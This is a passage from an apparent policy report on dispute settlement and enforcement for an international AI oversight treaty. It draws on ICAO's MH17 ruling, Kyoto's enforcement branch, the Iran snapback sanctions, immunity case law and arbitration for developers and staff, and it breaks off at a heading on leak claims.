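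The ICAO Council first ruled on the merits of a dispute in 2025 (ICAO, 2025). The case concerned Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which a missile destroyed over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, killing 298 people. The Netherlands and Australia brought the case against Russia in March 2022 (Pavliuk and Kizilov, *UN aviation agency recognises Russia's responsibility for shooting down flight MH17*, 2025). Russia lost its Council seat that October and stopped taking part in the case in June 2024. On 12 May 2025 the Council voted that Russia had failed to meet its obligations under international air law (ICAO, 2025), with a large majority in favour (Government of the Netherlands, *ICAO Council*, 2025). The two governments then asked the Council to order Russia to negotiate with them about reparation, on a fixed timetable.

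Russia appealed to the ICJ in September 2025. If the appeal takes as long as the Gulf states' did, it will end in late 2027, more than thirteen years after the attack. Under Article 86 of the Chicago Convention, an appeal suspends a Council decision, except for some rulings about airlines. A similar rule in an AI treaty would let State A suspend a finding for two years by filing an appeal.

The appeal to the ICJ is worth copying for disputes between states. Under Article 34 of the Court's Statute, only states can be parties to a case, and Russia's appeal meets that requirement because its opponents are Australia and the Netherlands rather than ICAO. Likewise, if State B had brought the complaint to the AI body's council, State A could appeal with State B as its opponent. If the body's own inspectors had started the case, no state would be the opponent, and the appeal would have to go to a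 different tribunal.

### Kyoto's enforcement branch

The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty that limited the emissions of industrialized countries, had a panel rule on compliance instead of a council of governments. The panel, called the enforcement branch, had ten members, who needed legal experience and did not represent their governments. Most cases began with independent experts' reviews of each country's emissions reports, so no government had to accuse another.

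The branch first tried to decide by consensus. If that failed, a decision needed three-quarters of the members present and voting. It also needed a majority among members from industrialized countries and another among members from other countries, so neither group could rule against a state without support from the other.

In April 2008, after a procedure that took less than four months, the branch found that Greece's system for estimating its emissions did not meet the rules, and suspended Greece from emissions trading under the protocol. Greece improved its system, and the branch restored its rights that November. This was a good result, but the dispute was about technical competence, and Greece had every reason to cooperate. A state with a secret training run would have less reason to.

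A state could appeal only against a decision about its emissions limit, and only by claiming that the branch had denied it due process. The appeal went to the conference of all members, which needed a three-quarters majority to send the case back to the branch. The decision remained in force during the appeal, unlike at ICAO.

Croatia made the only appeal, in January 2010, after the branch refused in November 2009 to let it add 3.5 million tonnes a year to the baseline for its emissions limit. The other governments had no deadline for deciding the appeal, and they still hadn't decided it when Croatia withdrew it in August 2011. Five independent lawyers would have been a better choice to decide a legal point than a conference of nearly two hundred governments.

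The protocol also had two weaknesses that no panel could fix. First, Article 18 required an amendment for any procedure with binding consequences, but governments set up the branch by an ordinary decision, so lawyers could dispute whether its penalties were binding. Second, a state could leave. Canada, which was far above its limit, announced its withdrawal in December 2011, before the branch could rule on its emissions. The founders of an AI body should put the panel and its powers in the treaty itself, and the treaty should keep states that leave answerable for breaches they committed as members.

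### Who judges the judges

A state that loses an internal ruling will say that the body judged its own case, and State A would have good grounds for saying so. The body's staff demanded entry, suspected a breach when State A refused, and collected the evidence. Its council may have written the definition of a military site, and would then decide whether it applied to State A. Several council members might be home to AI companies that would benefit if State A's developer had to stop work.

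The arguments for letting governments judge are relevant to choosing a penalty, but they don't help anyone decide how large a training run was. One is that governments have to enforce the result and may ignore a finding they had no part in making. Another is that a council can weigh consequences that lawyers would leave out, such as whether State A will quit the treaty.

Recusal removes the most obvious bias but not all of it, because State A's allies and competitors would still vote. Excluding every country with a frontier developer would leave a council that knew little about frontier AI. Recusal should apply to the states in the dispute and to any state whose government owns part of a developer that would gain directly from the ruling.

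**An independent panel** is a stronger protection, as long as the people who investigate don't sit on it. Kyoto's model would suit an AI body if governments elected the panel before any dispute arose. The panel would decide whether State A broke the treaty, and the council would decide what to do about it. The council could also be allowed to reject a finding by a three-quarters vote, with neither State A nor State B voting. Governments would keep some control, but a single ally couldn't overturn a finding against State A.

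Written reasons would take little work to produce and would help both sides. State A needs to know why it lost before it can appeal. Reasons also make it harder for the council to treat similar countries differently, since State A can cite an earlier decision. The body could leave classified details out of the published version as long as State A received the full text.

Many lawyers would limit appeals to questions of law, as the WTO did with its Appellate Body. This keeps appeals shorter and stops three judges from redoing measurements they may not understand. But an innocent state is quite likely to complain about a factual mistake, such as inspectors misreading a power meter or counting the same chips twice. The reasonable-basis test suggested above for arbitrators would catch the worst of these mistakes without retrying the case.

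Due process also requires the body to tell State A what it is accused of doing, show it the evidence and hear its answer before making a finding. The body does not have to take these steps before an inspection.

### The worked dispute by the hour

The guards turn the inspectors away on day 1. Under Article XI of the 2025 draft, only a member can raise a formal concern, so the body must either get State B to raise one or persuade the Council to propose an inspection itself. Suppose State B acts at noon on day 2. The table compares the draft with the chemical weapons rules, assuming inspectors land in State A a day after the request.

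| Step | 2025 AI draft | Chemical weapons rules |
|---|---|---|
| State B acts | Noon, day 2 | Noon, day 2 |
| State A must acknowledge the concern | Midnight at the end of day 3 | No such step |
| Council can block the inspection | At any time, if one member refuses to agree | Until midnight at the end of day 2, with 31 votes |
| State A must explain itself | Noon, day 7 | Not required before an inspection |
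| Inspectors reach the edge of the site | Not specified | Midnight at the end of day 4 |
| Inspectors get inside | Noon, day 8, if the Council agrees at once on day 7 | Midnight at the end of day 7 |

Under the draft, State B could save five days by requesting an inspection without waiting for State A's explanation. If both Council members agreed that same hour, State A would have to let inspectors in by noon on day 3, which is faster than the chemical weapons rules allow. But if State A has a seat on the Council, it can halt the process by refusing its consent.

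If State A keeps the gate shut after a valid order, the body has a much simpler case, because it only has to prove the refusal. Under the panel procedure suggested here, the staff could send their evidence to the panel and to State A on day 8. State A would have five days to reply, and the panel could hold a hearing on day 13 and issue a reasoned finding on day 18. The council would vote on its response by day 20. A finding would take until about day 110 at the pace of the Greek case, and more than three years at the pace of the MH17 case.

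The panel should rule only on the refusal at this stage. It doesn't yet know whether a prohibited run is under way, and a wrong finding would damage every later one. It could still decide that a state can't exempt a site merely by calling it military.

State A would have until day 28 to appeal under the ten-day limit suggested for arbitration, and could have an answer by day 88. The finding would remain in force during the appeal. If State A won, it could have the finding annulled, but its trading partners might already have acted on it. The developer isn't a member, so it has no role in this procedure and would have to pursue its claim about leaked secrets elsewhere.

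## Referral to the United Nations and penalties that apply by default

If a state ignores a finding of breach and no court can compel it, the oversight body can report it to the UN Security Council, whose sanctions bind every UN member. Any of the five permanent members can veto those sanctions, and two of them, the United States and China, lead in frontier AI. A penalty is much harder to block if it begins automatically unless governments vote to stop it. UN sanctions on Iran returned this way in September 2025, thirty days after three governments sent the Council a letter, and Russia and China couldn't veto them. An AI treaty could use the same rule with shorter deadlines.

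### Reporting a state to the Security Council

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, its Board of Governors must call on a state to correct any breach and must report the breach to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state doesn't correct it within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off technical help and ask for the return of equipment and nuclear material.

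Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives similar powers to the conference of all members. The conference may suspend a state's rights, recommend joint measures such as sanctions and, in especially grave cases, refer the matter to the UN. In an emergency, the OPCW's Executive Council can refer the matter to the UN directly.

Neither organization controls what the United Nations does after a referral. The Security Council can impose sanctions only if nine of its fifteen members vote in favor and no permanent member votes against. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions over chemical attacks in Syria. A permanent member can also veto sanctions against itself, because the UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only from votes on peaceful settlement. Since 2022 the General Assembly has held a debate after each veto, but it can only recommend sanctions.

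Referral can work when no permanent member is determined to protect the accused. The IAEA reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006 for failing to cooperate with an investigation. The Council demanded in July that Iran stop enriching uranium and imposed its first sanctions on Iran that December, 322 days after the report.

### The finding against Iran

The IAEA's Board next found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against. The resolution, IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), cites Iran's repeated failure since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material. The Board also found that the case raised questions for the Security Council, but put off reporting it to the Council.

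The same day, Iran said it would build another enrichment plant "in a secure location" (Michigan Public, *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility*, 2025). Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in nine days later. The IAEA pulled its inspectors out by the end of June, and Iran's parliament suspended cooperation. In September, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on a way to resume inspections. After the Board passed another resolution against Iran in November, Iran cancelled the deal (Davenport, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, 2025).

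The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, 454 days after the finding. The vote was 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions, and one government could not vote because it was behind on its dues, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026). Russia and China joined Iran in stating that the referral had no legal basis. In *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Arms Control Association judged Council action unlikely because Russia and China can each veto it.

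They could not stop the Council from discussing Iran, since the veto doesn't apply to procedural votes. On 27 October it adopted its agenda by 11 votes to 2, according to Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, then told the members that he still could not verify what had happened to Iran's nuclear material, including 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

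The IAEA's Statute requires a report but sets no deadline, so the Board could wait fifteen months. Waiting may have left room for diplomacy, but an AI body with ninety days could not wait that long. Its treaty should require the director-general to send any finding to the UN within a day.

### How the sanctions came back

UN sanctions on Iran had returned a year before that referral, through a different process known as snapback. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and the Security Council lifted UN sanctions. The other participants were China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain and the United States. Any participant could start snapback if it thought another was seriously failing to meet its commitments.

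| Stage | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| A commission of the deal's participants tries to resolve the complaint | 15 | 15 |
| Foreign ministers, an advisory board of three, or both at once consider it | 15 | 30 |
| The commission considers the board's non-binding opinion | 5 | 35 |
| The complaining state notifies the Security Council, which has to vote | 30 | 65 |

The participants could extend the first two stages only by consensus, so Iran couldn't prolong them alone. To limit delay in the last stage, the Security Council's president had to propose a resolution if no member had done so within ten days of the notification, according to *Iran* (2025) by Security Council Report, a research group that follows the Council.

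That resolution would have continued the relief from sanctions. If it failed, the old sanctions would return at the end of the thirty days without another vote. A Russian or Chinese veto would therefore only have helped bring the sanctions back. To keep the relief in place, Iran's supporters needed nine votes and no veto from the United States, Britain or France.

Britain, France and Germany notified the Council on 28 August 2025. They said Iran had more than forty times as much enriched uranium as the deal allowed. On 19 September the resolution to continue the sanctions relief got four votes, with nine against and two abstentions. A week later the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay by the same margin. The sanctions were due to return at 8 p.m. in New York on 27 September, according to Reuters' *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions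 fails* (2025).

This default rule bound the Security Council because the Council had adopted it unanimously in resolution 2231. An AI treaty alone couldn't bind the Council to a similar rule. The permanent members agreed in 2015 to a rule aimed at Iran, but the United States and China would be much less willing to accept one that could be used against them. The founders should therefore let the body apply default penalties without a Council resolution, though one would still help.

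### Was the snapback legal?

Iran argued that the three European governments had lost the right to use the deal's procedures because they had broken the deal themselves, by keeping some sanctions and failing to deliver its economic benefits after the United States left in 2018. Russia added that they had skipped the thirty-five days of talks. The three governments had begun that process in January 2020 but then suspended it. China blamed the American withdrawal for the crisis and pointed to major disagreements within the Council over whether anyone could invoke snapback.

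Britain replied that a participant only had to notify the Council of what it believed was significant non-performance, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The wording of resolution 2231 supports Britain, since the thirty days run from the notification and the resolution only encourages participants to use the deal's earlier stages. Russia's objection is stronger under the deal itself, which puts those stages first. Iran's objection is weaker because the Europeans had never left the deal. By contrast, when the United States tried to trigger snapback in August 2020, most of the Council refused to accept it because the Americans had left.

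The argument has weakened the sanctions, and no court has settled it. Russia and China maintain that the Council no longer has a mandate to deal with Iran's nuclear programme. In September 2026 the committee that oversees the sanctions had no chair (The National, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*, 2026). The panel of experts that was supposed to monitor compliance had a fixed term, unlike the committee, and on 17 September Russia and China vetoed its renewal, although eleven members voted for it (Massoud, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*, 2026).

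The sanctions came back by default, but appointing the people needed to monitor them required a vote. An AI treaty should keep monitors in place for as long as the penalties last. It should also specify which talks, if any, must take place before a member can start the process, and whether a member that is itself accused of breaches can still start it.

### Penalties the body can apply itself

**Loss of votes** is the easiest penalty to apply and probably the weakest. The IAEA's members can suspend a persistent violator's rights by a two-thirds vote if the Board recommends it. Syria lost its vote at the OPCW in 2021 but didn't comply until its government changed. State A would be unlikely to give up a valuable training run to keep its vote on a council.

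Cutting technical aid hurts only states that need it. In June 1994 the IAEA suspended its non-medical aid to North Korea, which had blocked inspections, and North Korea left the agency three days later. In 2007 the agency stopped or limited 22 of its 55 aid projects in Iran, but Iran kept enriching uranium.

Control over access to chips would give an AI body more power, because a frontier developer needs thousands of them. The body could run a shared pool of computing for members that can't afford their own, and suspend a violator's access to it. The treaty could also require members to stop selling chips to the violator. But an export ban would do little against a country that makes its own chips, and it would not stop developers from using chips already installed.

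Scher and colleagues describe stronger controls but leave them out of their draft. Manufacturers could build locks into new AI chips that stop them working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. Or the United States and China could each install a switch to shut down the other's data centres permanently. Licences are better for disputes because the body can restore them if it was wrong to withdraw them. But older chips would have no locks, and anyone who stole the keys could switch off a country's data centres. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that governments won't have such controls, and expects damage to a country's reputation to be the main consequence of cheating.

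The founders need to write these penalties into the treaty. The International Law Commission's 2011 articles on the responsibility of international organizations are the usual starting point, though they aren't binding. They deal with countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be illegal but are allowed in response to another's breach. Under Article 22, an organization can't take countermeasures against a member for breaking the organization's rules unless those rules provide for them. So if the treaty promised State A computing power and had no article on suspension, the body could break the law by withholding that computing power. A penalty that the treaty prescribes isn't a countermeasure, because the members agreed to it when they joined.

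Even where countermeasures are available, they must be proportionate and end when the state complies. They can never include force.

### Protective Actions

Article XII of the 2025 draft superintelligence agreement allows force. A member with "credible evidence" that anyone is building superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or is about to, may take Protective Actions. These include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres. The target may be a member, a state that has left or one that never joined.

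Under the draft, Protective Actions must be necessary and proportionate. Except in an emergency, they must also be a last resort, after measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. The attacker must publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and it may not annex territory or try to change the target state's government. Other members promise not to retaliate.

A member can act without waiting for the Executive Council to find a violation. The Council reviews the action afterwards and may impose the agreement's ordinary penalties if the action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed. But if the Council's consensus rule applied to these reviews, either the United States or China could block a ruling against itself. The draft gives the attacked state no right to compensation.

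Scher and colleagues argue that states will protect themselves regardless of a treaty's terms, so it is safer to set limits in advance. They consider deterrence essential because some governments may race to build superintelligence, wrongly expecting it to benefit them. They also hope the agreement's short deadlines will lead members to wait for a ruling before acting. Their legal argument is that superintelligence would threaten everyone's life and could arrive too fast for a state to defend itself later.

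The UN Charter is a serious obstacle to using force to stop a training run. Article 2(4) bans the threat or use of force against another state. The main exceptions are force that the Security Council authorizes and self-defence under Article 51 "if an armed attack occurs". A training run is not an armed attack, and although many lawyers accept that a state may strike first when an attack is imminent, it would be hard to show that a run due to finish in two months meets that standard. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 to prevent a future bomb, the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter.

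A treaty can't remove this obstacle, because the UN Charter prevails over other agreements under Article 103. One could argue that members consented in advance to strikes on their own territory, but that argument doesn't cover states outside the agreement, and lawyers would dispute whether a member's consent survives once it objects.

The precedents in the draft are also weaker than they look. One is the June 2025 bombing of Iran, which the Arms Control Association calls illegal. The strikes damaged Iran's nuclear sites, and by October 2026 Grossi's remote monitoring had found no sign of rebuilding, according to Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites*. But inspectors lost access to those sites and lost track of the uranium. Another is the American and British bombing of Iraq in December 1998, after which UN weapons inspectors did not return for almost four years. Strikes could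 destroy a data centre's chips, but they might also end the inspections that could reveal where State A had sent copies of the model.

An AI treaty would do better to leave out the military part of Article XII. States would keep whatever right of self-defence the UN Charter gives them, and the treaty wouldn't encourage them to claim more.

### A default rule for State A

The snapback rule made delay work against Iran. A similar clause could do the same to State A:

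> 1. If a Party refuses entry to inspectors, the Director-General shall notify the Party and the Council within one day. The Party shall admit the inspectors within three days of the notice.
> 2. If the Party does not admit them, the measures in paragraph 3 begin five days later, unless three-quarters of the Council votes to stop them. The Party concerned may not vote.
> 3. The Party loses its vote and its access to shared computing. The Organization does not renew chip licences for the site, and other Parties stop exporting AI chips to the Party.
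> 4. The Director-General shall appoint staff to monitor the measures while they last.
> 5. The measures end when inspectors have entered the site. A tribunal may suspend them earlier.

The director-general sends the notice on day 2, and State A has until day 5 to open the gate. If it doesn't, its allies have until day 10 to win the votes of three-quarters of the Council to block the measures. If they fail, the measures begin. If chip licences last fourteen days and the body renewed them on day 1, the site's chips stop working on day 15. State A would keep whatever it had trained by then but lose the last seventy-five days of the training run.

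The table compares this with the procedures used against Iran. For referral, it assumes that the body makes its finding on day 20.

| Procedure | Result |
|---|---|
| The clause above | Penalties on day 10, and the site's chips stop by day 15 |
| Snapback as the Europeans used it in 2025 | Sanctions on day 32 |
| Every stage of the 2015 deal | Sanctions on day 67 |
| Referral at the pace of 2006 | First sanctions on day 342 |
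| Referral at the pace of 2025–26 | Report reaches the Security Council on day 474 |

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal let one government start the process if it believed another had failed to meet its commitments. The clause instead depends on inspectors being refused entry, which they witness themselves. This makes the clause harder for a rival to abuse, and the penalties can begin without anyone having to prove what is inside the building.

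State A may still be telling the truth about the site. If so, it can end the penalties by letting security-cleared experts make a limited inspection of the power meters, or it can ask the tribunal to suspend the penalties. Because the licence penalty covers only the disputed site, penalising State A by mistake wouldn't switch off chips in its hospitals or banks.

The clause would be much weaker if the chips had no locks, because State A could finish the run despite the other penalties, although it might struggle to expand later. According to Finke, the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, and a country cut off from foreign chips might need far longer to equip one.

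State A could also try to escape by leaving the treaty. Finke recommends four months' notice, and Scher and colleagues require twelve. Under either rule, if State A gave notice on day 10, it would remain bound by the treaty until well after the run was due to finish.

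## Disputes with AI developers, staff and other private parties

Private parties would probably bring most of the oversight body's disputes. Developers would contest inspections, licence refusals and leaks, and the body's own staff would contest dismissals. The body's immunity would normally stop them from suing in national courts, so the treaty should offer them arbitration or an independent tribunal. If it doesn't, some national judges may hear their cases despite the immunity. The body could sue a developer in a national court, but it would then risk having to answer related claims.

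### Why immunity matters here

Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement by Mr. Mario Oyarzábal on the Third Report*, told his fellow members of the International Law Commission that organizations have far more disputes with private parties than with states. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's caseload, which consists mostly of private claims, supports this. The ILO's Administrative Tribunal, which hears staff complaints against dozens of organizations, decided about nine cases a month between July 2003 and February 2005. It issued judgment number 2232 at the start of that period and, according to the United Nations legal yearbook for 2005, had reached number 2408 by the end.

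Almost none of these claimants could have gone to an ordinary court. Reinisch (2025) notes in *Third report on the settlement of disputes* that the League of Nations began without immunity of its own and got it only through a 1926 agreement with Switzerland, its host. Since 1945, most founding treaties have granted organizations the immunity they need to do their work. Lawyers disagree about whether an organization has any immunity if no treaty grants it, so the founders of an AI body should include it in the founding treaty.

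An inspectorate needs immunity from lawsuits more than most organizations do. If it had none, a developer could ask a judge in State A to ban the next inspection, and State A's government would have no reason to object. But immunity can have exceptions. The Philippines' headquarters agreement with the Asian Development Bank, printed in *Recent Documents* (1967), allows lawsuits over the bank's borrowing, presumably because investors want to be able to sue a borrower. An AI body could accept lawsuits over rent and office supplies without endangering its inspections.

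### The Commission's guidelines on private disputes

The International Law Commission's guidelines 7 to 12 are meant to reconcile immunity with a private party's right to a remedy. The Commission adopted them on first reading on 29 May 2026, according to its *Daily Bulletin* (2026). Guideline 7 limits this part of the text to disputes between organizations and private parties. The table summarizes guidelines 8 to 12 and the wording choices that Fife explained.

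| Guideline | What it provides | Choice of wording |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | The parties settle disputes in good faith, with regard for any "disparity between them" | "Should", because "shall" might demand too much if readers took "party" and "dispute" very broadly |
| 9 | States respect an organization's immunity, which protects its independent and effective work | "Is to be respected", a compromise between "should" and "shall" |
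| 10 | Organizations try to settle disputes, provide "appropriate modes" for doing so and respect access to justice | "Endeavour" for settling, because "shall settle" would promise a result; "shall" for providing the modes |
| 11 | Courts or "reasonable alternative means", such as arbitration and staff tribunals, become more widely accessible | "Shall" for the minimum standard: the means must be effective and not arbitrary |
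| 12 | Procedures that resemble a court's have independent, impartial adjudicators and due process | "Human rights requirements", because "fair trial guarantees" seemed too narrow |

Several members wanted guideline 9 to use "shall" rather than "should", because treaties already oblige states to respect immunity and "should" would make this sound optional. Others replied that guidelines are only recommendations. The committee also dropped "jurisdictional" before "immunity" so that the guideline covers seizure of an organization's property as well as lawsuits.

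The "shall" in guideline 10 comes from section 29 of the 1946 convention on the UN's immunities, which covers contracts and other private-law disputes. The guideline also covers other claims. An AI body would comply by setting up a suitable procedure, even if it did not waive its immunity and some disputes remained unsettled. Founders who want a binding duty would need to put it in the treaty.

Oyarzábal criticized an earlier draft of guideline 8 for letting the parties choose freely how to settle a dispute. A dismissed employee has little real choice if the organization can refuse every option except its own mediator. He also wanted guideline 12 to require that procedures be accessible to people who are poor or don't speak the organization's language. The committee added the phrase about disparity but not the accessibility requirement. In an AI dispute the disparity may favour the company,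 since a frontier developer could have more lawyers than the body has inspectors. According to Fife, the phrase covers that situation too.

### Where immunity has given way

Richard Waite and Terry Kennedy worked for years as programmers at the European Space Agency's operations centre in Darmstadt, although other companies formally employed them. When the agency stopped using them in 1990, they argued that it had become their employer under German labour law. German courts dismissed the case because the agency had immunity, and the two men complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Germany had denied them access to a court.

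In Waite and Kennedy v. Germany (1999), the judges unanimously found no violation but said that states can't escape their human rights duties by handing work to an organization. An important factor was whether the men had "reasonable alternative means" to protect their rights. The judges thought so, because the men could have tried the agency's appeals board or sued the companies that had hired them out. The board was a doubtful alternative, since it heard staff complaints and the agency denied that the men were staff. An AI body that borrows evaluators from private laboratories would create the same problem.

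Some national courts have since used this test to reject immunity. In 2009 Belgium's highest court let a former employee sue the Western European Union, a defence organization, because its internal appeals commission was not independent enough. But in 2013 the European Court of Human Rights upheld the UN's immunity against relatives of people killed at Srebrenica in 1995, even though they had no other way to bring a claim against it. American judges also upheld the UN's immunity in 2016, against Haitians who blamed UN peacekeepers for a cholera epidemic. The UN had refused to consider their claims, but the judges held that its duty under section 29 to provide a remedy was not a condition of its immunity.

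**Jam v. International Finance Corporation (2019)** limited immunity for a different reason. The corporation, the World Bank's arm for lending to businesses, had lent $450 million for a coal-fired power station in the Indian state of Gujarat. Local fishermen and farmers sued the corporation in Washington, saying the plant had damaged their water, air and livelihoods. A 1945 American law gives international organizations "the same immunity" as foreign governments. The Supreme Court held 7–1 that this means the immunity governments have today, which excludes many commercial activities, rather than the nearly complete immunity they had in 1945.

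The villagers still lost, because lower courts found that their claim was mainly about conduct in India and the commercial exception therefore didn't apply. The case ended in 2022. The Supreme Court also noted that an organization's founding treaty can give it stronger immunity. If the United States joined an AI body whose treaty didn't provide that, the exception could matter. Compulsory inspections look like government work, but private firms sell AI safety tests, so a developer could argue that testing its model for a fee was commercial.

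In M.L.D. v. Philippines, a labour case under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the UN Human Rights Committee applied a test much like the European one. More than 170 states have joined the Covenant. According to Fife's summary, organizations must provide a reasonable alternative way to settle disputes with their staff, and it must not be arbitrary or deny justice. Neither the United States nor China lets individuals complain to the Committee, and its views aren't legally binding, but they can influence national judges. Gamboa (2025) suggests that Philippine courts use their power to review grave abuses of discretion to help employees whom immunity would leave without a remedy.

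Under these rulings, an AI body can best protect its immunity by having a good internal procedure for resolving disputes, because a court has less reason to intervene when it sees a fair alternative to litigation. Oyarzábal would go further and make immunity in future agreements conditional on such an alternative. That would be risky for a body that conducts inspections, because a national court could declare its procedures inadequate in the middle of one. A safer treaty would guarantee immunity and separately oblige the body to arbitrate.

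### Arbitration for developers

An AI body could put an arbitration clause in every licence for a training run and every contract for access to a data centre. It should also put the clause in the licence application form, so that the clause covers developers whose applications the body refuses.

The treaty's dispute clause should cover companies that have signed no agreement with the body. INTERPOL, the international police organization, accepted such a clause in its headquarters agreement with France, which sends "any dispute between the Organization and a private party" to arbitration. After China detained INTERPOL's former president, Meng Hongwei, on corruption charges during a visit, his family used the clause to claim that INTERPOL had failed to protect and assist them. Reinisch reports that the arbitrators issued an award in 2021, but its contents remain secret.

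Private claimants have won substantial money through arbitration. In January 2001 the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, forced its private shareholders to sell it their shares. Some thought the price too low and went to arbitration under a 1930 treaty. In September 2003 the arbitrators raised the price they received by about half. They also made one investor pay the bank's costs from a US lawsuit that the investor had brought despite its duty to arbitrate.

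Cost is a common objection to arbitration. According to Oyarzábal, Austria told the Commission that arbitration is so expensive that organizations and private parties hardly ever use it. A company training a frontier model could easily pay, but a start-up or a university laboratory might not be able to. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's shortcuts for cost-sensitive cases would help such claimants.

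The treaty's clause might read:

> 1. A developer may bring an arbitration claim that the Organization wrongly refused a licence, exceeded its inspection powers or failed to protect the developer's information.
> 2. A claim does not delay an inspection. The tribunal may order the Organization to replace an inspector or secure copied files.
> 3. The tribunal shall return an application for a new decision if it finds that the Organization wrongly refused a licence.
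> 4. The Organization shall hold insurance or reserves to pay awards, up to a limit that the Council sets each year.

Paragraph 3 prevents arbitrators from approving a dangerous training run themselves. Paragraph 4 is necessary because a developer that won a case would find it hard to seize the body's property. Its limit is a concession by developers, whose stolen model weights could be worth far more, but without a limit one award could bankrupt the inspectorate.

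### Tribunals for staff

Employees have the most established alternative. An organization can accept the jurisdiction of the ILO's Administrative Tribunal if the ILO's Governing Body approves, as the IAEA and the OPCW have done. An employee first goes through the organization's internal appeal and then has ninety days to file a complaint with the Tribunal. The judges can cancel a dismissal, order reinstatement or award compensation.

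The tribunal has even ruled for the head of an inspectorate. In April 2002 the OPCW's members voted to remove its director-general, José Bustani, after a campaign by the United States. The OPCW argued that the tribunal couldn't review the decision, but the judges held that a director-general has the same right to complain as other officials. In July 2003 they set aside his removal and awarded him lost pay and €50,000 for the harm to him personally. They reasoned that officials can't remain independent if governments may dismiss them at will.

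The Bustani case is reassuring for an AI evaluator who loses her job after complaining that her managers hid a test result. But the judgment came 450 days after the vote to dismiss him, and Bustani didn't return to his post. A government might accept a later ruling against the dismissal if it could remove a director-general just before an inspection. The AI body's rules should let the tribunal suspend such a dismissal within days.

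Contractors usually can't use staff tribunals, so the body should give evaluators it hires as contractors an arbitration clause or extend the tribunal's jurisdiction to them. Employees can't count on a human rights court to resolve their disputes. The Council of Europe's *The case-law of the European Court of Human Rights on employment disputes* explains that in most cases brought by staff of international organizations, the Court has found no link between the organization's decision and the state the employee accused.

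### An ombudsperson and a confidentiality commission

An ombudsperson investigates complaints and recommends a solution, usually without the power to order one. The committee's explanation of guideline 11 allows this option. It suits a small developer that wants an apology or a correction, but it may frustrate someone with a large loss. In 2013, the International Finance Corporation's ombudsman office criticized the corporation's supervision of the Gujarat power station, but the villagers went to court because the office couldn't award them compensation.

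The UN Security Council created a stronger model in 2009, an ombudsperson whom those on its al-Qaida sanctions list can petition for removal. Since 2011, the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after sixty days unless the sanctions committee unanimously rejects it or a member refers it to the Council. More than a hundred people and entities have used the procedure, many successfully. An AI ombudsperson's recommendations could take effect the same way in smaller disputes, such as those over the return of a company's documents, but with a much shorter deadline.

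A company can't bring a leak claim to **the Chemical Weapons Convention's confidentiality commission**. Under the treaty's annex on confidential information, the commission considers breaches that involve both a member state and the OPCW. Governments nominate its members, and it doesn't appear to have ever decided a dispute. The annex also exempts the OPCW from liability for leaks by its staff. The director-general must investigate suspected breaches, can discipline the staff responsible and may waive their immunity in serious cases. A company could then sue the inspector, but the inspector couldn't pay enough to cover the loss of a frontier model.

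Governments had a reason for this exemption, since their contributions would fund any damages. But a leak could hurt an AI developer more than a chemical company, because model weights may be most of what the developer owns, while a chemical plant's process is usually one of many secrets. Developers would probably lobby their governments against an AI treaty that copied the exemption. The seabed treaty's rule, which makes the Authority liable for such leaks, is the better one to follow.

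### When the body sues a developer

Immunity doesn't prevent an organization from suing. Reinisch finds that organizations rarely sue in national courts but usually face no legal obstacle when they do. In 1950 the UN won damages in an American court for cargo lost or damaged on a ship. A few years later it sued a shipping company in Montreal for money it was owed, and the judge rejected the company's claim that the Secretary-General had no authority to represent the UN.

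To sue in a country's courts, the body needs legal capacity under that country's law. In Britain a treaty alone doesn't provide this, so the government normally makes an order under a 1968 act. In the United States, the 1945 law at issue in the Jam case gives capacity to organizations that the country has joined and the president has designated. An AI treaty should require each member to pass any necessary legislation before it ratifies.

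Suing in a non-member's courts can be much harder. The Arab Monetary Fund, based in Abu Dhabi, sued in England to recover money that its former director-general had allegedly embezzled. Because Britain was not a member, the Fund had to argue through three levels of English courts before the House of Lords recognized it in February 1991 as a body created by its host country's law. An AI body's host country should incorporate it under domestic law from the start, so that the body can use the same argument if a developer moves assets to a non-member.

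Besides the capacity to sue, the body needs a claim against the company, and a treaty normally binds states rather than companies. Members could pass laws that require developers to admit inspectors and let the body enforce that duty. Or the developer could promise access in its licence, in which case the body could sue for breach of contract and ask for an urgent injunction, which judges in many countries can issue within days.

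Suing a developer in a national court could have serious drawbacks for the body. The court would probably let the developer bring a counterclaim on the same subject, as the 1961 Vienna Convention does when a diplomat sues. The body might also have to disclose its inspection records. In England, a claimant seeking an interim injunction normally has to promise to compensate the defendant if the order turns out to be wrong, so the body could have to pay for thousands of idle chips. It should therefore use national courts for unpaid fees and stolen equipment, and seek an injunction against a developer only for a site where the government isn't claiming a military exemption, because State A's judges would probably defer to its government on that question.

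### The developer's leak claim

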